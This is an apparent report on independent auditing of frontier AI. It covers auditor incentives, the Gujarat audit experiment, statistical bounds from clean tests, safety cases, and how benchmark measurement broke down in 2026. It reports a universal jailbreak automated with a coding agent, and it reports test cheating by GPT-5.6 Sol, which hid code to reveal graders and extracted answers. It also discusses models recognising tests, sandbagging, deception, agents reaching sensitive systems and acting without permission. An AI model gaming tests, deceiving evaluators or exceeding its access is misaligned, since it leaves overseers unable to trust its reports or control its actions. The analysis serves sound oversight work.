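Shopping for an auditor can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. If five firms each have a 20% chance of missing a certain fault, a company with that fault that may hire only one of them has a 20% chance of a clean report. If the company can try all five in private and publish only the most favourable report, its chance rises to 67%, assuming the firms' mistakes are independent. Stricter firms also lose business over time, so the market becomes more lenient even if no auditor lowers its standards.

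Current contracts make it hard to detect when a developer shops for a lenient auditor. Developers and evaluators negotiate terms case by case under strict confidentiality, and sometimes do not disclose who the evaluator was. Developers also have considerable influence over the scope and timing of the work, so they could keep even a strict auditor away from a problem.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

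The best test of what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year randomised experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent the results to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost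 roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
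- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Results were especially poor for particulates (soot and dust), where 59% of plants broke the limit but standard audits caught only 7%, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013).

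Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Their honesty depended on the system rather than on which firms did the audits. Many firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported higher pollution when the plant had not hired them.

The plants then cleaned up where the regulator was likely to act on honest reports. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the fall in emissions at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and all of it came from the dirtiest plants. Part of the measured difference comes from a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure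 or cut off power in over 70% of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those just over it.

A parallel experiment supports this explanation. In their report to the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same economists found that doubling government inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. They called that analysis preliminary.

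The researchers introduced the four changes together, so nobody can say which of them produced the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks them, they can take the money without auditing properly. If the colleges check readings but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still attract customers by being lenient. If the regulator assigns auditors but lets the fee fall below the cost of measuring, auditors can't afford to take the measurements. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

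In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now matches auditors to plants, and each plant pays a fixed fee, so it can no longer choose its auditor or bargain over the price.

The Gujarat study's account of the problem probably applies to frontier AI better than its remedy does. An engineering college can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again, and an overseer could rerun an AI auditor's benchmark in much the same way, but no instrument measures whether a developer's managers listen to bad news. Paying auditors for accuracy might therefore lead them to focus on the parts of a company that are easiest to measure. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so a bad match between auditor and plant did little harm and lasted a year. A frontier auditor may need most of a year to learn how a developer works. For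 complex settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, though that also gives auditor and client more time to become friends.

### Credit ratings and Enron

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl explains that banks could shop for grades. If an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. A strict agency would have immediately lost its share of a booming market, while the penalty for leniency was years away and never large enough to threaten the firm.

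Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. One found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the team handling new business, and that the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study is an experiment, but both found bias where financial incentives would predict it.

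Of the three cases, the rating agencies are closest to frontier AI. A few expert firms judged complicated products for large repeat customers, and when they were wrong, much of the loss fell on people who had no part in the deal. Some economists expect firms in such a concentrated market to guard their reputations because each has so much to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept the argument but think recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets need supervision to keep reports reliable. AI auditors would have an even weaker incentive to be accurate, since defaults eventually expose bad ratings, while a dangerous model may never cause the catastrophe that would expose its auditor.

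The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost its reputation and its customers after Enron, an energy company it audited, collapsed in 2001 having hidden its debts. But according to Scholl, governments have since chosen not to destroy large accounting firms, for fear of leaving too few of them. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. Frontier AI would run into this problem sooner. If only three firms could perform an AAL-2 audit, banning one would remove a third of the supply, so the firms would have less reason to fear a ban.

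After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the oversight board on which Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors". The board decides which firms may audit listed companies and can fine those firms. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. A firm that earns more from consulting than from auditing has more to lose by annoying the client. The same rule would suit an AI evaluator that also sold advice on safeguards, and it would work no matter how few developers there were.

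Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, wanted Congress to go further and make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. American companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

### The case for competing private regulators

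Some people who accept all this evidence still want developers to choose among private verifiers, provided the government decides what the verifiers must achieve. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They gave a fuller account in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and a law journal published a revised version in 2026.

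Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI, and that industry can but has no democratic mandate to decide how much danger or discrimination the public should accept. They therefore propose dividing the work. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes, and require every company in the field to buy the services of one of them. Each private regulator would write detailed rules, monitor its customers and might have the power to fine them. The government would audit the regulators and could suspend or revoke their licences.

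Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a developer may switch regulators, as it may switch auditors now. The licence sets how well every regulator must protect the public, so that they compete only on cost and efficiency. A regulator that invents a cheaper way to catch the same faults wins customers, and that prospect attracts investors, as well as engineers whom a ministry couldn't afford. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on their work, adds that competition between private bodies would help society discover new ways to govern, including ways that use AI.

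Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as their example for frontier models. The government would announce a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose methods justify "high confidence" that terrorists could not get significant help from the model. The group would review the companies often and replace this general principle with more specific requirements as it learned more.

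Fathom, a non-profit that promotes a similar scheme, calls its verifiers IVOs, as California does, but would have the government set the outcomes they verify. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, developers take part voluntarily. Those that pass earn a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. If customers come to trust the seal, developers can use safety as a selling point. An IVO that loses its independence from industry loses its licence. An earlier Fathom paper cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tested and certified consumer products for much of the twentieth century, as a precedent.

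Scholl thinks verifiers in such a market would compete on speed and price, and standards would drift towards the minimum the government allowed. He doubts that customers would prevent this. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire inspector because their own building may burn down, but a buyer of an AI service bears only a small part of the risk and may take an undemanding verifier as a good sign, since the developer can then concentrate on features. Fathom's scheme also lacks the fines that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose. Assigning verifiers at random is the obvious remedy, but Scholl argues that it would remove the competition that was supposed to produce better methods.

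Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, competition on price is harmless, and even welcome, if the licence guarantees the quality of verification. Whether it can depends on how often things go wrong. Car accidents are common enough for a government to compare the accident rates of two verifiers' customers, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a careless verifier has five customers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. After ten years there is a 60% chance that nothing has happened, and the verifier's record will look the same as a careful competitor's.

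A government would have to test the verifiers directly, for example by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by David Rahman that recommends that an employer secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments attack a drone regulator's procedures to see whether they withstand it. For frontier AI, a developer could train a model to hide a dangerous ability, and the regulator could include it among the models that a verifier examines. This would be expensive, and the planted fault might be easier to find than a natural one. But if a verifier missed it, the government would have a reason to revoke the verifier's licence before a disaster.

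Random assignment also harms competition less than Scholl suggests, because verifiers can still compete to please the regulator even if they can't compete to please developers. Gujarat paid its more accurate auditors 50% more than its least accurate ones. An AI regulator could give more work to the verifiers that found the most planted faults, which would give them a commercial reason to improve their methods.

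Fathom has since moved some way towards Scholl's position. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026) says verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and voluntary for harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory part, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many, so the scheme no longer relies mainly on competition for the most dangerous systems. Fathom also criticises a recent OpenAI proposal to let developers hire their own auditors, because the proposal does not include government licensing or rules on conflicts of interest. Those protections would help, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the licensed verifiers.

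### Comparing the remedies

Most of the proposed remedies deal with one source of pressure and leave others in place.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The auditor's fee no longer comes straight from the client | The client may still choose the auditor, and contributors may influence the fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | The client cannot shop for an auditor or dismiss one | Political pressure on the regulator; a small choice of auditors |
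| Limit on revenue from one client | The auditor can afford to lose any single client | The value of being known as lenient |
| Cooling-off period | Staff are less likely to judge their old work or hope for a job soon | Friendships, and jobs after the period ends |
| Ban on equity | The auditor does not gain when the developer's value rises | Fees, access and future jobs |
| Refusal of payment | The auditor has no fee to lose | Dependence on access and on donors |

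Pooled funding gained an important supporter in June 2026, when Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. According to Fathom, the framework calls for standards, licensing and pooled funding to build up a supply of qualified evaluators, with safeguards to stop developers from shopping for lenient ones. It is right to ask for both, because an auditor paid from a pool but picked by the developer has as much reason as before to please the developer. Contributions also have to be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years, because a company that can stop paying after a bad report keeps most of its power over the auditor.

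In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the organisation that American brokerage firms fund to regulate themselves under government supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for their own ratings. FINRA's rules give public members a majority on its board, but these critics worry that such members can acquire conflicts of their own. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe. This division is sensible because paying for equipment gives a company much less influence over the result than paying for the work of setting the standard.

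Insurers could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues like this option because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But the policy limit caps that loss. An insurer that covers a developer for $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so insurers are better placed to pay for audits of ordinary harms than of catastrophic ones. Brundage and colleagues also suggest levies on the industry and payments from business customers in high-stakes fields. They don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies, but they wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

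Limits on the share of revenue an auditor can earn from one client work badly when there are so few clients. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier AI companies would need at least ten clients of equal size to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit. If each of the twelve companies with safety frameworks in May 2025 hired one auditor, only one specialist firm could comply with either limit, and no other specialist could compete with it or check its work. A 25% limit would allow three. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher than in other professions, or that auditors take on other kinds of work. A large accounting firm would easily meet any of these limits, so a strict one would favour accountants over the specialists who understand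 the models.

Banning auditors from holding equity in developers could also leave too few experts to do the audits. Many experts hold shares in a developer, and former employees of a private company may not be able to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would forbid direct holdings only for the lead auditor and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They take the same approach to cooling-off periods. If a long one would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do narrow technical work for the team but not lead it. These compromises are reasonable as long as the lead auditor can tell when a specialist is going easy on a former employer, and for that the lead auditor needs some of the specialist's expertise.

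The simplest remedy is to refuse developers' money, which a non-profit can do without waiting for a new law. This suits research groups that examine a few models a year. It would be hard to extend to regular audits of the whole industry, because philanthropists would then be paying to audit some of the richest firms in the world. Evaluators may also be reluctant to contradict their donors' views on AI.

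For a field this small, the most promising combination is probably a compulsory levy, a fixed fee and a regulator who assigns each developer an auditor for two or three years. Random selection matters less than it did in Gujarat, because with four or five qualified auditors, some of whom have conflicts of interest, there may be only two left to choose from. It is more important that the developer has no veto and that somebody repeats part of the auditor's work. The regulator would also need enough expertise to notice a bad audit, and enough independence from the companies to assign a strict auditor to one that the government wants to succeed.

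None of this helps an auditor whom the developer can shut out. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want any agreement with a developer to secure funding and access together for several years, covering both internal and released systems, so that the company can't quietly withdraw either. The agreement would have to run well past the first report, because a developer is most likely to want a new auditor just after reading a report.

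## How test results become a safety finding

An auditor with secure funding and full access still has to turn test results into a conclusion. Suppose a team spends a month trying to get a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and never succeeds. The team can truthfully report that it found no failure. Calling the model safe is also a claim about questions the team didn't ask and attackers other than the testers. Statistics can support part of that claim, but the rest requires an argument.

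### What a clean test establishes

Let *p* be the chance that the model gives harmful help on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that would still produce no failures 5% of the time, the auditor solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

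A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The tester who tugged at 300 car-seat buckles can't rule out a rate of 1%, which is 10,000 times what the maker claimed. A team would need about 3 million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million, which would take nearly six years at one trial a minute. Running many trials at once would shorten that, unless an expert has to read every answer. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the team needs 4.7 million trials in total.

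The 95% is the chance that the team would have seen at least one failure if the failure rate were exactly at the bound. It isn't the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker makes. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This follows from the definition of the bound, since *n* clean trials can't rule out a failure rate at which *n* attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To rule out success by a patient attacker, a team has to make many more attempts than the attacker will.

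### Why the formula flatters the evidence

The formula treats each trial as a random draw from the inputs the model will receive, but attackers choose their inputs. Suppose one phrasing in ten million gets past a filter. A million random trials would probably miss it, and the auditor would report a bound of three in a million. An attacker who finds the phrasing, or reads about it on a forum, can use it every time.

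OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that testers at the British AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a single attack pattern that works on many requests. It got the model to produce prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. The testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that stored the pattern and reapplied it after each refusal.

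A thousand prompts may also amount to far fewer than a thousand trials. Suppose a team writes 100 questions and rewords each ten ways. If all ten versions of a question succeed or fail together, the team has run 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%. More generally, when prompts come in groups of *m* whose outcomes have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* prompts are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the thousand prompts are equivalent to about 180, for a bound of roughly 1.6%. The team can't estimate *ρ* from a run with no failures, because it can't see whether failures cluster. Copies of a model are even more alike than reworded questions, because they all have the same weights and therefore the same flaws, whereas one buckle can break because of a flaw in its own plastic.

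AI models can perform very differently in real use than in tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared benchmark-based estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI agents handle their researchers' real work. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for vague instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The comparison is rough, since Naam derived the benchmark figures from a general index of ability, and people who know a job well finish it faster than the skilled newcomers whose times METR uses. In this case the tests made models look more capable than they were at work. Tests could instead understate a dangerous ability, because a determined attacker may give the model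 more time and better tools than the tester did.

An average can also hide a weak spot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on its own agents, reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Safeguards may be just as uneven. If 1,000 trials without a failure are split equally across 20 topics, each topic has only 50 trials, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 6%.

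### What a safety case adds

Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases rather than trying to prove tiny failure rates by testing alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case starts with a claim and sets out the evidence for it, why that evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions on which that reasoning depends.

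A safety argument can support a failure rate so low that testing it directly would take too many trials. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past the model's own refusal, then a filter, then a monitor that blocks the account. If the team tests each layer 300 times and sees no failures, the upper bound on each layer's failure rate is 1%. If the layers fail independently, all three fail together at most once in a million attempts, and the team has run 900 trials instead of 3 million. But that bound depends entirely on independence, and a request in disguised language that gets past the model may well get past the filter and the monitor too.

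For example, a developer might claim that for six months after release, a specific version of its model, with its present safeguards, will give novices no material help with a biological weapon. The developer would first have to define "novice" and "material". A novice might be someone with no laboratory training, and help might be material if it raises a novice's chance of completing a difficult step by more than a stated amount compared with using a search engine.

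| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption | Where an auditor would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of difficult steps covers every practical route to a weapon | Interviews with biologists and weapons specialists | The specialists have thought of all the routes | Ask specialists who haven't seen the list to find another route |
| Even without safeguards, the model does not help novices with those steps | A randomised trial using harmless organisms | The harmless work is as hard as the real work, and volunteers try as hard as a terrorist would | Check the size of the trial, and whether volunteers had good tools and learned to use the model well |
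| Safeguards block whatever help the model could give | A month of attacks by expert testers | Real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers | Hire a new team with more time and a bigger budget |
| The results still apply to the product on sale | Records of settings, monitoring of accounts, security tests | Nobody steals the weights or loosens the filter | Compare the live product with the tested version, and try to break in |

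The randomised trial looks like the best evidence in the table, but its small size is a weakness. A trial with 100 volunteers using the model and 100 working without it would miss a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10% about three times in four. The developer could then report "no statistically significant effect" for a model that makes novices twice as likely to succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the trial would need about 435 people in each group.

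An auditor should also look for single mistakes that would undermine several parts of the case at once. For example, the trial and the attacks on the safeguards both rely on the list of difficult steps. If there is a 5% chance that the list omits the route a terrorist would take, and the model would help with that route, the whole case has at least a 5% chance of being wrong, however well the developer ran the tests.

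The wording of the claim also deserves suspicion, because the developer writes the case and can choose a claim it knows it can defend. A case about novices, for example, leaves out the graduate student who already has most of the skills and might need help with only one step. An auditor can counter this by asking which results would have led the company to abandon the claim, and whether anyone wrote them down before the tests.

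### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models because agents had behaved unexpectedly and gained access to sensitive places. On 28 September it made the clearest move towards safety cases of any leading developer by publishing *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Towards safety cases* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of ability.

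The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Together these suggest an argument that the model is unlikely to attempt harm, that it could not escape its test environment if it did, and that somebody would stop it in time. To support the first claim, developers would avoid rewarding models for exploiting loopholes and would track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. For containment, they would attack their own test environments using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. For monitoring, they would keep records that nobody can alter and use an alert system that can pause a run automatically.

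*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that under the guidelines several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the training run. Those in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

Individual vetoes are a good idea because one worried person can stop a run without persuading the others. But the managers all work for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate case for using the model internally or releasing it. An auditor would also question the checkpoint attacks, since a checkpoint's failure to escape is weaker evidence about the more capable final model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, didn't know whether the guidelines would be enough but thought carrying them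 out in full would be "miles ahead" of existing practice.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It also trained frontier models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models try to break out. An outside auditor could usefully ask to see the objections that staff raised to each safety case and a record of how often anyone used a veto.

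### When the measurement itself gives way

Every safety case depends on measurements of what a model can do, and some of the best-known measurements became unreliable during 2026. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the human expert time at which the predicted chance is one half.

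A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate and tasks that evaluators choose. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. The shorter figure matters to a manager who wants to leave an agent unattended, while a criminal who can keep trying may accept a success rate well below 50%. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

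In June, how cheating was scored made a much bigger difference. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol hid code in an interim submission to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. On another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

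| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

None of these three ways of handling cheating is obviously right. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though skill at finding loopholes should also worry an auditor. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The same problem had appeared on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4, whose estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when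 reviewers disallowed successes that came from cheating.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but it is weaker than one from a working test. OpenAI, the company being audited, supplied the scores, and relying on the trend could miss a sudden departure from it, which an auditor would want a test to catch.

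METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed similar misbehaviour in its own use of the model and told METR about it. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to hide it. This is reasonable, but it makes a cleaner report hard for an auditor to interpret, because either less misbehaviour or less detection could produce one. METR wrote that telling the two apart takes deep access to the company's internal systems and can't be done through a traditional pre-release test. Catching clumsy concealment is also only limited evidence that a company would catch skilful concealment.

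Tests can also become too easy. If a model completes nearly every task, the tester can't tell how much further its ability extends. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart, the most famous in AI, might soon be obsolete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

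Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

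Harder tasks leave more room to measure improvement, but a computer can't mark most open-ended work. Human marking is slow, and markers disagree. It also limits the number of trials, which loosens the upper bound on a model's success rate. If a model fails all thirty human-marked attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would rest on other evaluations too, but mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text and needs no test tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare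 between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI computes its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator might still use perplexity to decide when to look more closely, but an auditor couldn't learn from it whether a model helps with weapons.

### Models that recognise tests

The results of a behavioural test are a reliable guide only if the model would act the same way when nobody was testing it. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, examined this for GPT-5.5 by leading the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6% to 100%, so there was little sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. But in 52% of these samples, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it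 suspected a test of its alignment. No comparison samples without the threat showed signs this strong.

If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the trials in which it was suspicious give no evidence of how it behaves in real use. If it were suspicious in 52% of 1,000 clean trials, only 480 would be informative, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to about 0.6%. Even the higher figure assumes that the model mentions every suspicion in its reasoning.

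Auditors can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of actual use, and can read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. The second method can fail if the developer trains the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, because the model may learn to leave out any mention of being tested. METR credited OpenAI for not training its model this way. An auditor who relies on a model's reasoning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model.

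### How to run a test worth relying on

In guidance published in May 2026, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state which of three kinds of claim they are testing: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. The claim determines the right harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry. To compare models fairly, an evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To find out what one model can do, the evaluator needs elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance with the strongest setup a capable user could plausibly have. To test safeguards, the evaluator needs the strongest plausible attacker.

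A dangerous model can look harmless if testers don't draw out its full abilities. In one of the British institute's hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI rightly says that evaluators should present such a score as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, since a model that usually fails can still be useful to an attacker. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker would pay $2,500 per success on average.

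Full elicitation is risky because it often involves switching off safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found its models acting beyond the intended boundaries of such tests.

The guidance has the limits one would expect from a developer writing about tests of its own products. OpenAI wants evaluators to use Codex as the minimum setup for its models and supplies its own advice on elicitation. Both help because OpenAI knows its models best, but a careful auditor would also use tools and attacks that OpenAI didn't choose. OpenAI also says it has not resolved how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Its proposed safety cases for training depend partly on that question.

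Auditors can borrow pre-registration from medicine. Before testing, they write down what counts as a failure, how many trials they will run and how they will treat cheating, and file the plan with somebody else. Without this, a company could repeat a test until it liked the result. If a model's true failure rate were 0.3%, a developer that ran the 1,000-trial test 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one run with no failures to show the public. Pre-registration would have fixed the headline figure for Sol at 11.3 hours, since METR already had a rule for cheating. It would not have made that figure a good measurement, so auditors should also specify in the plan when they will declare a test invalid.

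Having a second team reproduce a result can show whether it depends on the first team's software or skill. The second team needs to see the evidence and test the same version of the model, so the developer has to keep a copy after replacing it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers can see METR's conclusion but can't judge whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way. A second auditor with equal access could make that judgment.

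Tests also become less informative when they are reused. Even if the developer never trains on the questions, it will fix the failures an auditor reports, and a later clean run on the same questions mainly shows that those fixes worked. An auditor can split the questions at random, show the developer one half and keep the other hidden for the next round. If the model then does much better on the half the developer saw, the fixes were too narrow.

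### What auditors can conclude now

Current methods are good at showing that something is wrong. One reproducible demonstration is enough to establish that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard can fail. Comparisons with an earlier model are also fairly dependable when the tests stay the same. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and would proceed with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could make that decision without knowing how safe either model was in absolute terms.

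Auditors can also confirm facts about a company's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it promised and kept its monitors on. They can conclude that a model lacks an ability if the model falls far short in tests, even with strong elicitation, and shows no sign of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The margin has to be wide because better tools or a bigger budget could close a narrow one.

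No auditor can yet support a claim that a highly capable model will resist every attacker, that it has no hidden harmful tendencies, or that its chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a million. The first two claims cover attacks and behaviour that nobody has seen. Supporting the third would take either more trials than anyone will run or a safety case whose assumptions nobody knows how to verify.

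For the virus example, an honest finding would be narrow: "In 1,000 attempts based on 100 questions, five testers with 40 hours each got no answer that two virologists considered useful from the 3 March version with its filters on." Readers can then ask whether the people they are worried about would have more than 40 hours to try.

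## What voluntary outside assessments have done and found

For three years after the pause letter, most outsiders who examined frontier models did so by invitation. METR, the non-profit that publishes the time horizons, worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on what it called "informal" trials of pre-release testing. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but no formal arrangement entitled it to see the next model.

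### Tests before release

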